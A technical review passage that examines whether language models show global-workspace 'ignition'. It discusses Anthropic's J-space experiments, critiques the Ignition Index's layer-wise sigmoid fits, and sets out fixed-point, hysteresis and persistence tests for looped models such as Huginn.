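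Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier finding parallels theirs. They describe it as a finding about middle layers, although the earlier study's main experiment measured only the final layer. Their study adds recordings from every sampled layer, a comparison between the J-space and the rest of the activation, and the distribution of responses across sentences.

The comparison makes it harder to treat sharp switching as a special property of a workspace. Trained language models may generally switch sharply when an input lies between two meanings that lead to different predictions. That could also explain the difference between the book texts and the country names, since mist and dust lead to similar continuations, while two countries require different facts even in the same sentence. Model size may also matter, since the larger Qwen2 models showed less difference between similar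 and dissimilar texts. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

### The tests that Dehaene and Naccache proposed

Anthropic published three invited responses to the study as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache wrote theirs while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions. They proposed three tests of ignition:

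| Proposed test | Closest experiment by Gurnee and colleagues | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the contrast of an image and look for a threshold in the J-space but not in earlier layers | Changed the proportions of two country names | Does a weak content enter all at once or by degrees? |
| Present stimuli exactly at threshold over many runs and look for two clusters | Compared sentences at each pair's most ambiguous blend | Do clusters remain when the thresholds match? |
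| Have the model hold two contents at once and look for interference | Did this with two concepts, and with a concept and a calculation | Does the winning content exclude the other completely? |

The contrast test would vary the strength of a single content, which the blended-input experiment did not do. Dehaene and Naccache expect responses in earlier layers to "rise monotonically" with contrast, meaning that they never fall. A response with a sharp threshold also rises monotonically, so the test would have to distinguish a smooth rise from an abrupt one.

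For the second test, the experimenter has to supply the variation between runs. Adding random noise to the image would work, but would also vary the effective threshold. Unlike in a brain experiment, the experimenter knows the exact noise on every trial and can check whether it fully predicts the outcome.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of the third test. Claude copied a sentence while concentrating either on citrus fruits and farm animals, or on citrus fruits and the value of 3² − 2. At positions where one task's content was among the lens's top ten words, they counted how often the other task's content was too. For the two concepts, the figure was 46%, close to the 53% in a control that took the second task from a separate prompt. For the concept and the calculation, it was 9%, compared with 29% in the control.

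A calculation therefore tends to displace other content from the positions it occupies, but two concepts coexist almost as if they were independent. The interference modestly reduced how often the answer to the calculation reached the lens's top five words somewhere in the response, from 95% of trials when Claude had only that task to 72% when it had both. This is evidence of limited capacity, but it does not establish ignition, because tasks would also interfere if they shared a limited resource in a graded way.

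Dehaene and Naccache updated their commentary to include these results. They accept that the later layers move quickly to an "all-or-none representation of one of the possibilities", and that the dual-task results point to a limited capacity. They still conclude that ignition has not been fully demonstrated. This fits the evidence, because the blended-input experiment tests a choice between contents, and their theory also requires all-or-none entry.

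They also suggested a test related to persistence, based on experiments in which people learn to connect two stimuli separated by a gap. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic adapted it by giving Claude sequences in which the first word determined the last, so that "river" always came last when "violin" came first. In preliminary results, removing J-space content impaired Claude's prediction of the last word when other words came between it and the first word, but not when the two were adjacent. The J-space seems to help bridge the gap, but the result does not require activity that lasts from one word to the next, because attention can retrieve the first word's stored vector.

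### Other comments and replications

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and colleagues list four conditions for a global workspace: specialised modules, a bottleneck, global broadcast, and selection that depends on the workspace's current state. Ignition is not among them, and a system could meet all four with graded entry into the workspace, so evidence for a workspace in this sense is not necessarily evidence for ignition.

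Their discussion of selection suggests a way to extend the blended-input experiment. They would expect competition for entry to a unified workspace to depend on what it already contains, and they note that nobody yet knows the mechanism by which information enters the J-space. An experimenter could add a related concept to the J-space, such as a language spoken in one of the two countries, and measure whether the threshold moves. If it did not, the switch would look more like a fixed response to the input than competition within a workspace.

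Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models have a space for intermediate results. He is less convinced by some of the study's finer claims about its structure, which come from the part of the study that includes the blended-input experiment. He thinks some of the evidence may have other explanations or may not hold for other models, and he offers no firm opinion on whether the space is really like a global workspace.

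Nanda's team reproduced several of the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but did not list the blended inputs among its replications. The team found that the boundaries between groups of layers were less clean than in Claude, with two or three overlapping bands where Claude has a single workspace. If that is typical, it may be hard to tell whether a switch in another model coincides with the start of its workspace.

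The team's preliminary experiments also show a different response to ambiguity. When a line of text could be either prose or verse, the lens often gave Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean", soon followed by "song" or "poem". At least in this model, natural ambiguity can itself be represented before the model settles on one interpretation. A measurement along the line between two interpretations would miss this representation.

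Other replications have focused on the lens. *JLence*, an independent project, reproduced five of six main findings on Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. It did not reproduce selectivity, because changing a J-space concept in these models also affected automatic processing, which had been largely unaffected in Claude. The project did not try the blended-input experiment. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the lens failed to replicate on that older and much smaller model. These results make it risky to assume that every model has a J-space, but they do not affect the main measurement of the switch, which needs only a model's activations and so could be repeated on any open model.

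The contrast test is also becoming easier to run. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the J-lens to models that process both images and text. One version reads concepts from the part of the network that processes the image, and another reads them after the model has combined the image with a question. The paper uses these lenses to study other questions, such as how the wording of a question changes which concepts they can read. An experimenter could use the same lenses while gradually raising the contrast of a picture of a bicycle, and check whether "bicycle" emerges smoothly in the image layers but abruptly in the later ones.

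## The Ignition Index, a measure of steepness across layers

Rahbar designed the Ignition Index to compare architectures. It gives one number for any network with layers, whereas Anthropic's blended-input experiment followed one kind of choice through a single model. The index is high when information about a sentence becomes readable abruptly, within a few layers, and low when it builds up gradually. In tests on 12 language models, transformers scored higher on average than models without attention. But the index measures the slope across layers at a fixed input strength, and many of the fitted slopes are steeper than the spacing of the layers can support.

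### How the index works

The procedure first weakens the input. At signal strength s, it replaces each content token, with probability 1 − s, by a padding or unknown token, so the text is intact at s = 1 and fully masked at s = 0. Rahbar used six strengths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The paper also describes adding noise to the embeddings and swapping content words for random ones, but all its main results come from masking.

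The next step is to train a linear probe at each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property of the input from a network's activations. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, for example, trained one to tell normal sentences from scrambled ones. It multiplies the activation vector h by a vector of weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result into a probability:

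p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))).

Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the activations contain information about the property that can be extracted with a weighted sum.

Rahbar's probes read the residual stream at the last token. Five of the seven tasks concern grammar, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. The other two concern named entities and syntactic roles. For each model, task and signal strength, Rahbar plotted the probes' accuracy against the layer number ℓ and fitted a sigmoid with four parameters:

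f(ℓ) = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀))).

Here y_min and y_max are the low and high levels of accuracy, ℓ₀ is the midpoint of the rise, and β is its steepness. The Ignition Index is β, capped at 300.

### Results

The average β was 130.0 for nine feedforward transformers and 68.7 for two sizes of Mamba. Mamba is a state-space model, which has no attention and carries information through the text in a fixed-size running state. Rahbar attributes the difference to attention, which lets any position draw on any earlier one and so resembles the broadcast in a global workspace. Huginn, a looped model, averaged 111.0 across its depth, although Rahbar had predicted it would score highest. It averaged 234.8 across its repetitions.

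Two other predictions failed. β did not consistently increase with model size. In the Pythia family, it rose from 60.5 at 70 million parameters to 175.7 at 1.4 billion, then fell to 157.9 at 6.9 billion. β did not consistently increase with signal strength either, and several models had their highest values when half or more of the content was masked.

### Slope over layers and slope over strength

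The paper's abstract describes the fit as a function of input strength, but the formula uses layer number. Del Cul and colleagues' masking experiment, which Rahbar takes as a model, varied the effective stimulus strength. A curve over layers instead shows where in the network a property becomes readable.

Probe accuracy can rise steeply across layers even in a network with no threshold. Suppose a single attention block copies information about the subject noun to the last position. Probe accuracy at that position jumps at the next layer, so β is high. Yet the size of the copied signal could be exactly proportional to the strength of the original.

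The index can also miss a real threshold. In Anthropic's experiment, a probe trained to tell which country made up more of the blend could succeed in both early and late layers, because it only has to detect which side of a boundary the activation is on. Its accuracy would stay flat while the representation became much sharper. A probe can also be as accurate on a small, clean signal as on a large one, so its accuracy may not reveal a jump in activity.

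For the same reason, the failed prediction about signal strength is weak evidence against workspace theory. The theory predicts a jump in the response at some strength, but it does not clearly imply that a stronger stimulus should become readable over fewer layers.

### Transitions narrower than one layer

The transition width is 4.39/β, as for any sigmoid of this form. The paper defines β per layer, but its graphs and table use depth as a fraction of the whole network. If β refers to the whole depth, the width in layers is the number of layers times 4.39/β. The table compares the widths under both readings with those Rahbar reports.

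| Model | Layers | Mean β | Width in layers if β is per layer | Width in layers if β is per whole depth | Width reported by Rahbar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 60.5 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 8.7 |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 104.7 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 9.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 175.7 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 204.0 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 183.6 | 0.02 | 1.0 | nearly flat |
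| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 135.3 | 0.03 | 1.6 | 31.4 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 64 | 78.9 | 0.06 | 3.6 | nearly flat |

On either reading, the calculated width is about one layer or less for eight of the nine transformers, so a typical curve would have at most one or two points on the slope. GraphPad, which makes curve-fitting software, advises that one or two points between 10% and 90% are too few to define a slope. If β is per layer and the midpoint lies halfway between two layers, the curves for β = 20 and β = 300 differ at every layer by less than 0.005% of the accuracy range, which is too little for any realistic set of test sentences to detect.

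The reported widths match neither calculation, and the one for Pythia 70M is larger than the whole network. Averaging may explain part of the mismatch. Two fits with β = 300 and β = 1 have a mean β of 150.5, which corresponds to a width of 0.03, but their mean width is 2.2. An average β is therefore a poor guide to the typical transition when some fits are very steep and others nearly flat. Gemma 2 9B has the second-highest average of the nine transformers, yet the paper's table marks its profile, like those of both Mamba models, as nearly flat.

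Of the 504 fits, 116 (23.0%) reached the cap of 300. Most of these were at signal strengths of 0.2 or less, where accuracy was near chance. This can happen because β does not depend on the height of the rise, so a random fluctuation from 50% to 51% can have the same β as a sharp transition from 50% to 95%.

This is also the simplest explanation for high values at weak signals. Rahbar suggests that weak information either crosses a threshold in one layer or fails to cross, but at s = 0 masking has removed the content that would have to cross.

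Without the fits that reached the cap of 300, the averages fall to 77.2 for transformers and 36.4 for Mamba, and the ratio between them rises from 1.89 to 2.12. Rahbar is right that the cap did not create the gap. But fits with slopes of 100 or 200 remain, and those slopes may be just as uncertain. The averages also depend on the cap's value. The paper's counts imply that 94 of the 378 transformer fits reached the cap. If the cap had been 1,000 and the same 94 had reached it, the average for all transformer fits would have been about 307.

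An analysis of training raises further doubts. In Pythia 410M, β rose from an average of 39.6 to 66.0 at training step 256, which Rahbar interprets as an early reorganisation of the network. In Pythia 1.4B, β was near zero from step 4,000 to the end of training, even though the last checkpoint is the finished model, which averages 175.7 in the main results. The training analysis used only 200 sentences per task. If that caused the discrepancy, β is too sensitive to the amount of data to support comparisons between models.

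A sigmoid may also be the wrong shape, because it can only rise or fall steadily. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, trained probes to find the position of an answer in a long text. Accuracy peaked before the last layer in all 42 combinations of model and task. In Pythia 1.4B, it reached 99.3% at layer 10 of 24 on one task and fell to 82.8% by the end. Other properties have no clear transition. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that inflection, such as whether a noun is plural, stays readable throughout a model. The steepness of a sigmoid fitted to such a curve would mostly reflect noise.

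### Shuffled labels

Rahbar's main control repeats the procedure with randomly shuffled labels. With intact text, β averaged 113.1 for the real labels and 11.8 for the shuffled ones across 11 models. Huginn was missing because its run exceeded the time limit.

The control adapts an idea from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), in which John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave each word a fixed random label. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High selectivity suggests that the probe detects something the network represents.

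Rahbar compares slopes instead of accuracies. The large difference in slope is good evidence that the steep curves for intact text depend on real properties of the sentences, but it is not evidence of two stable states. A network would have a steep curve with real labels and a flat one with shuffled labels whether it copied grammatical information to the last position in one step or amplified that information through feedback.

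The shuffled-label control also gave a puzzling result, with six models having a β of exactly 0.0 on every task. Shuffling the labels should keep accuracy near chance, as heavy masking does, yet heavily masked inputs often produced the maximum β. The shuffled probes may have given the same answer for every sentence, which would make their accuracy exactly constant. Whatever the cause, the control should include heavily masked inputs, where the fitting problem is worst.

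### Transformers and Mamba

The gap between transformers and Mamba is less certain than its p-value, below 10⁻¹³, suggests. All the Mamba fits come from two closely related models, so they are not independent evidence about state-space models in general. The Mamba class average of 68.7 must also come from a different set of fits, because the two models average 111.5 and 78.9, and any average of those figures would lie between them. Averaging the models' own values gives 149 for transformers and 95 for Mamba, a smaller ratio of about 1.6. Pythia 70M, a transformer, has the lowest value of any model.

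The task can also affect which architecture has the sharper transition. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small four-layer models to track whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. In Mamba, the answer was hard to read until the last layer, where it became almost perfectly readable, while in the transformer it became readable gradually across layers. When the task was to track how deeply brackets were nested, the depth was already perfectly readable in the transformer's first layer and became gradually more readable across Mamba's layers. Mamba's more abrupt transition on the first task is evidence against attention itself being the cause of abrupt transitions.

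*Where meaning lives* (2026) found that the method of extracting a word's representation changed the layer profile about as much as the choice of model or architecture did. Rahbar probed only the last token, so the results might change if the probes used the verb or its subject instead.

### Huginn's two axes

Rahbar interprets the higher value across repetitions as evidence that recurrence produces ignition. According to the appendix, however, the depth curve also counts each repetition as a layer. Most points on both curves therefore come from repetitions, so the difference between 111.0 and 234.8 does not cleanly separate the effect of depth from that of recurrence. On one task, β across repetitions was 299.9, almost at the cap.

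A steep rise across repetitions may mean only that Huginn reaches an answer early. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) could read the answer to an easy question after two or three repetitions, and it stayed readable through all 16. Such a curve has only a few points before its plateau. Mixing points from different parts of the loop would add another problem, because Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Chain-of-Thought* that the readability of Huginn's states jumped between the blocks of its loop, depending on the decoding method.

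### Measurements that would test for ignition

Rahbar acknowledges that layer depth is an imperfect substitute for time and that standard transformers lack reverberation, so the index can capture only "structural ignition analogs". Rahbar also notes that a probe shows what information can be read from the network, which may differ from what the network uses, and that activity at the last token cannot show whether information has spread.

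A first improvement would be to plot the existing measurements against signal strength, separately for each layer. Masking is a poor way to vary strength because it removes whole words. Judging agreement requires both the subject and the verb, and at signal strength s, both survive with probability s², or in 36% of sentences when s = 0.6. A network that judged those sentences perfectly and guessed on the rest would be right 68% of the time. Its average accuracy would rise smoothly with s even if every response were all-or-none. Adding graded noise to the embeddings, as Rahbar proposed, would weaken each sentence more evenly.

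The experimenter should record the probe's score, w · h + b, for each sentence as well as the number of correct answers. Using the same probe at every strength would make the scores comparable, and they could then show whether the signal jumps in size at some strength and whether responses form two clusters. With thresholds matched across sentences, the experimenter could use a push-and-return test to check whether later layers restore the signal.

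Rahbar suggests checking whether the network uses the information by removing it at the transition layer and measuring the effect on later processing. In Jiang's experiments, deleting the direction that a probe had used did not remove the information. A newly trained probe was as accurate as before, because other directions carried the same information. Deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance damaged the models' performance far more. In the pretrained models, deletion did the most damage several blocks before the layer where the information was most readable, so the layer where β places the transition may be the wrong place to remove it.

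Tests for hysteresis and self-sustaining activity would still need a looped network. In *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026), a simulated workspace opened when its input rose to 0.305 and closed only when the input fell to −0.305. When Wang and Reid removed the input from Huginn, which has the highest Ignition Index when measured across repetitions, the answer became unreadable within one repetition.

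## Measuring stable states and persistence in looped networks

Removing the input from Huginn tested for one mark of ignition, activity that outlasts its input. Looped networks allow tests for the other three as well, because their state carries over from one repetition to the next:

x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u).

Here x_t is the state after t loops, u is the input, and F is the computation the network repeats. At a fixed point, F(x, u) = x while u stays constant. An experimenter can set the state and the input separately and repeat a run exactly, which is impossible with a brain. The main complication is that looped networks differ in how they start and receive input.

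### Starting states and inputs

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and three parts, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Two layers turn the text into a vector e for each token. A block of four layers then runs repeatedly, and two final layers turn the last state into a prediction of the next token. The loop is

s_0 = random noise,

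s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}),

where R is the repeated block and s_i is the state after i loops, with 5,280 numbers for each token. Huginn therefore receives its input again in every loop, and it normally draws a new random starting state for every token it generates. In training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32.

Huginn's input, e, is constant across loops, and the starting state does not depend on it, so an experimenter can look for fixed points and compare different starting states without altering the model. To sweep the input, the experimenter has to keep the old state when e changes instead of drawing a new one. Removing the input is harder because the looped block received one in every loop of its training, and a vector of zeros may be unlike anything it has processed. The average of e over many texts would be a more natural choice, and getting the same result with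 several neutral inputs would be more convincing.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) contrasts Huginn with Ouro, a looped language model that repeats its whole stack of layers. Ouro receives the token embeddings only as its starting state, so changing that state means changing the input.

A deep equilibrium model defines its result as a fixed point, z* = f(u, z*), and usually finds it with a numerical equation solver. As Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) note in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, this definition also allows unstable fixed points. The solver's steps are not the network's own dynamics, so to test whether a solution is stable, an experimenter has to apply f repeatedly from a nearby point.

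| Network | Starting state | Input during the loop | What the tests require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | Left over from earlier inputs | New at each step | No changes |
| Deep equilibrium model | A first guess, often zero | Constant | Plain repetition in place of the solver |
| Huginn | Random noise | The same e in every loop | A carried-over state for sweeps and a neutral e for pulses |
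| Ouro | The token embeddings | None | An added input, which makes it a different network |

### Searching for fixed points

The most direct way to look for two stable states is to find all the fixed points under one input:

1. Hold the input u constant.
2. Collect several hundred starting states from ordinary runs, runs on other inputs and random noise.
3. From each start, adjust x to minimise q(x) = ½|F(x, u) − x|².
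4. Keep the points where q is practically zero, and merge duplicates.
5. At each remaining point, calculate the Jacobian ∂F/∂x, which describes how one loop changes a small disturbance. The point is stable if all the eigenvalues of this matrix have absolute values below 1.

This method comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. They wrote it for networks in continuous time, where F is the rate of change, so they minimised ½|F|², and stability requires eigenvalues with negative real parts. Running a network finds only its stable states, but minimising q also finds unstable fixed points, which often lie on the boundary between starting states that lead to different stable states.

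Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a recurrent network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each output had to show whether the latest pulse on its own input was +1 or −1, so there were eight possible memories. From 600 starting points, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Another 16 had a single unstable direction, and the other two had four each.

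They then gave the network gradually larger pulses. Larger pulses took it closer to one of the unstable points, and pulses above a certain size moved it to a different memory. This is much better evidence for two stable states than a steep response curve, because it identifies both states and the boundary between them. The memories also lasted between pulses, without input. But the task required lasting memories, so the result mainly shows that the method works.

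Some minima of q are not fixed points. The one-variable model becomes a looped network if each loop replaces x with the level towards which the activity was moving:

x_{t+1} = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(wx_t + I − 1))).

Its fixed points are the same as before. At w = 2 and I = 0, the eigenvalue is 0.17 at the two stable states and 2 at the unstable state between them. At w = 1.65 only the low state exists, but a search that starts from high activity stops at x = 0.81. There q is about 0.0001, which could be taken for zero, but each loop still lowers the activity by 0.016. Sussillo and Barak call such places slow points. They help explain what a network does, but an experimenter could mistake one for a second stable state.

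Rounding can make a slow point look like a stable state. Many language models run in a 16-bit number format, bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. At w = 1.68, one loop should lower an activity of 0.82 by 0.0009, but the result rounds back to the old value, so the activity never falls. Experimenters should confirm a stable state with more precise arithmetic.

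The method requires a lot of computation for a large model. For a 100-token text, Huginn's state has 528,000 numbers, and the full Jacobian would have about 280 billion entries. An experimenter can estimate the largest eigenvalue without calculating the whole matrix, by following a tiny disturbance through many loops and rescaling it after each one.

A test for a stable state has to check all the tokens together, because attention connects them. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts the vectors that attention stores for each token as part of the state. It reports that tokens in Huginn settle after different numbers of loops, and that later tokens can settle before earlier ones.

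### Sweeping the input

To test for hysteresis, the experimenter changes the input gradually and lets the state carry over:

1. Choose two texts of equal length and blend their vectors: e_λ = (1 − λ)e_A + λe_B.
2. Start at λ = 0 and loop until the state stops changing.
3. Raise λ by a small step, continue from the last state, and record the response. Go up to λ = 1 and back down.
4. Repeat with more loops at each step, to rule out lag.
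5. As a control, repeat the sweep but reset the state to the same starting value at every step.

With the reset, the response depends only on λ, so the upward and downward curves must coincide. If they don't, something other than the state has carried over, such as stored attention vectors the experimenter forgot to clear.

The choice of reset also affects where the loop switches. In the one-variable loop at w = 1.5, if the activity carries over from one input step to the next, the loop switches on at an input of 0.354 and off at 0.146. If the experimenter resets the activity to 0 at every step, the loop switches at 0.354 whether the input is rising or falling. With a reset to 1, it switches at 0.146. Comparing the two resets therefore measures the same gap without a sweep, much as the frog-egg experiment did.

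Nobody appears to have published such a sweep of a language model's own state. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) comes closest. It added a variable for emotional tone to a language-model agent and measured the area between the falling and recovering parts of the variable's path. The area was zero by construction when the variable had no memory, 4.36 with simple persistence, and 21.19 with strong inertia. But this memory was outside the language model, and lag alone would produce an area that grows with inertia.

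The evidence is better for one half of a hysteresis loop. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) varied the input embedding of a trained looped reasoning network while keeping its weights fixed. At a critical value, a stable state that gave a wrong answer collided with an unstable state, and both vanished. A computer-assisted proof confirmed this collision, which is a saddle-node bifurcation, the event that ends each branch of a hysteresis loop.

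If the input were then swept back, the wrong state would reappear at the same critical value. But a network that had moved to another stable state would stay there until that state vanished too, which could happen at a different input or not at all. The return sweep would directly measure the input at which the network leaves its new state, if it does.

### Giving a pulse and removing it

The test for self-sustaining activity compares how long a response lasts with how slowly the network forgets anyway:

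1. Run the network on a neutral input until it settles.
2. At this resting state, find the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, μ.
3. Switch to the real input for a number of loops, then return to the neutral one.
4. Keep looping, and measure how far the state is from the resting state.
5. Compare the decline with |μ|ⁿ, the factor by which the slowest disturbance shrinks in n loops.

If μ = 0.9, a disturbance falls to about a third of its size in 9 or 10 loops. If μ = 0.99, it takes about 100 loops to fall that far and 458 to fall to 1%. Simple decay can therefore explain a response that fades over 50 loops in such a network, without a second stable state, but not one that is still at full strength after 1,000 loops, when only 0.004% would remain.

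A response can also outlast this estimate without sustaining itself. At w = 1.65, the resting state of the one-variable loop has an eigenvalue of 0.13, so small disturbances almost vanish in two loops. But activity that starts at 1 takes 14 loops to fall below one half, because it passes the slow point at 0.81. Experimenters should therefore also search for a fixed point near the lingering activity.

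Researchers should calculate μ with the input removed, because the same network may forget at a different rate when the input is present. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports figures for Huginn with its input present. The relative change in the keys (the vectors that attention uses to find relevant tokens) was 0.54 at first, 0.044 between loops 16 and 17, and 0.014 at the end. If the last figure is for loop 32, the changes shrank by about 7% per loop in the second half of the run. At that rate, traces of an earlier state could last a dozen loops or more without sustaining themselves.

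Wang and Reid found that an answer became unreadable within one loop, which is evidence against a self-sustaining state in Huginn. This evidence is not decisive, because an unfamiliar input might disrupt a state that would persist under a neutral input. The answer could also persist in a form that their lens could not read. Comparing the full states after different questions would help test for this hidden persistence.

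### Repeating one input from different starts

Looking for two clusters is easier in a looped network than in a brain:

1. Choose an input, preferably one that is ambiguous between two answers.
2. Run the network from many starting states: random noise, the final states from other inputs, and states that an optimiser has chosen to produce a different result.
3. Once the runs have settled, check whether they have reached the same state.
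4. Repeat with a little random noise in every loop, to see whether each result survives small disturbances.

In a brain, a varying threshold can split the responses to one stimulus into two clusters. A looped network, however, applies the same rule to the same input on every run, so if some runs settle in one state and some in another, the network has two stable states. The experimenter should check that the runs have settled by comparing the last several loops, not just the last one, because two runs may be at different points in the same repeating cycle.

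Anil and colleagues call a network path independent if it reaches the same long-run behaviour, either a fixed point or a cycle, from every starting state. If the network's response to an input is path independent, it cannot have two stable states for that input, because different starting states would then lead to different long-run behaviour.

One way to measure path independence is to run the network on two inputs, swap the final states, and run it again on each input from the swapped state. The score is the average cosine similarity between each input's old and new final states, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. This procedure is also a good test for hysteresis, because each second run starts from a state that the other input produced.

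One of their maze-solving networks scored 0.32 and found the right path in 87% of cases. When an optimiser chose the starting states, the score fell to 0.09 and the accuracy to zero. Another network scored 1.00 and solved every maze, and the optimiser found no starting state that changed this. Path dependence in the first network was therefore a weakness that made it lose information about the maze it was given, not a useful memory.

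Training can encourage or discourage path independence. Anil and colleagues retrained 12 networks to track whether a string had an odd or even number of ones. Starting half the examples from random noise made the networks more path independent and more accurate on longer strings. Penalising agreement between different starts had the opposite effect. Training networks to solve problems with one right answer may therefore discourage bistability.

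A high score does not rule out ignition. The score is an average over inputs, and bistability may occur for only a few of them. The one-variable loop with w = 1.5, for example, has a single stable state for almost four-fifths of the inputs between 0 and 1. Cosine similarity also does not depend on strength, so weak and strong versions of the same pattern would count as identical. A small number of starts can also miss a rare outcome. If 1% of starts lead to a second state, 100 random starts will miss it 37% of the time, and 300 will miss it 5% of the time.

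### Looped reasoning and language models

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn from several starting states. For many tokens, the state settled at a fixed point, while for others it orbited or drifted steadily in one direction. The paths were similar whatever the starting state, which is evidence against bistability for the texts they examined.

Starting each token from the previous token's final state saved Huginn one or two loops on average. This fits with every starting state leading to the same final state, since a better start should then need fewer loops. But Huginn's training on random starting states taught it to ignore them, and random noise may be a poor way to reach a second stable state that depends on particular content. Starting from the final states of other texts would be a harder test.

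*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on 256 mathematics problems by measuring how far each state was from the state after 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted into a looped model all settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting. Each layer inside the repeated block settled at its own fixed point, so a settled network still repeats the same cycle of states in every loop.

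Untrained 12-layer networks reached stable fixed points with most methods of normalisation, which rescales the vectors, when the input was supplied again in every loop. Without the repeated input, none of the networks was stable. Networks using Ouro's normalisation method were unstable either way, so the missing input may not be the only reason Ouro drifts.

*BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) found similar convergence in Huginn and four sizes of Parcae on 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens each. These results show that the models have fixed points, but not how many, because a bistable network also settles from each starting state. To count the fixed points, researchers would have to run the same text from different starting states, as Geiping and colleagues did.

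Blayney and colleagues also give a partial explanation of the stability. For some models, the update has the form

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Be + (a nonlinear part),

where the matrices A and B describe the direct effects of the old state and the input. If the nonlinear part were absent, the state would settle only if every eigenvalue of A had an absolute value below 1. In three converted models, the largest was between 0.45 and 0.52. This does not rule out two stable states, because they can come from the nonlinear part. The one-variable loop has no linear part at all, so A is 0, and yet it is bistable at w = 2. The analysis also does not apply to Huginn or Ouro, which normalise the state itself.

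If a looped network receives its input only at the start, its fixed points are isolated for almost all weights, as Labovich (2026) proves in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*. The input can determine which fixed point the network reaches, but it cannot move that point. If the network settles and still gives different answers to different inputs, it must have several stable states. These states may only store information about the input, so they are weak evidence for anything like a workspace.

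If the network does receive its input again, the fixed point can move smoothly as the input changes, and one stable state per input is enough. Labovich's experiments fit this account. On the odd-or-even task, every network without a repeated input had zero accuracy when the strings grew from 32 to 512 bits.

The clearest evidence of two stable states comes from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small looped network that solves puzzles. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) mapped its behaviour on a puzzle where its state was drawn to one of two points, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. The network solved the puzzle in one or two steps when it started closer to the right point, but when it started closer to the wrong point, it stayed at the wrong point for a long and varying time, or forever.

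The runs in which the state never left the wrong answer are good evidence of bistability. The runs in which it did leave are less clear, because a state cannot leave a stable fixed point while the rule and the input stay the same. Those runs may have passed a slow point, and minimising q near the wrong answer would show whether they did.

### Workspaces that forget and workspaces that latch

A network can have the layout of a global workspace and still be unable to ignite. In *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive*, Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine (2023) studied networks in which a central subnetwork connects to all the others, which are not directly connected to each other. They looked for conditions under which the whole network is contracting, meaning that any two runs with the same input approach each other exponentially, whatever their starting states. A contracting network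 therefore cannot have two stable states for the same input.

Suppose that there are p subnetworks, including the central one, and that each would forget its starting state at a rate of at least λ if it were alone. Let g be the steepest slope of the function that the connections apply to activity. The whole network is contracting if the strength of every connection matrix is below

λ / (g√(p − 1)).

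A matrix's strength here is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. With λ = 0.6, g = 1 and nine specialist subnetworks around the centre, the limit is 0.2.

In the simplest case, bistability becomes possible just above this limit. Suppose each subnetwork is a single unit and all connections are excitatory, with strength ℓ. A small, lasting rise in the centre raises each specialist by up to ℓg/λ times as much. Together, the nine specialists then raise the centre by up to 9(ℓg/λ)² times the original amount. This factor reaches 1 at exactly ℓ = 0.2. Above that, the feedback can amplify itself, as in the one-variable model when kw exceeds 4, and with an S-shaped response two stable states appear for some inputs.

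In larger networks, the condition guarantees contraction but is not necessary for it, because inhibitory connections can keep a network stable above the limit. Ennis and colleagues used such connections. Their workspace network of 24 subnetworks classified small colour images, presented as long sequences, with 62.6% accuracy and only 34,313 trained parameters. It failed to learn when they removed the constraint that kept it stable. A central hub can therefore be useful in a network that cannot ignite, so finding a hub in a language model is not evidence of ignition.

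By contrast, the simulated workspace in Ryota Kanai's *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (August 2026) opens at a drive of +0.305 and closes at −0.305, so it can be in either state at zero drive. Kanai compares the two states with an index of how well the workspace passes activity between other parts of the network, and through how many separate channels. The index is 0.0019 in the closed state and 1.249 in the open one.

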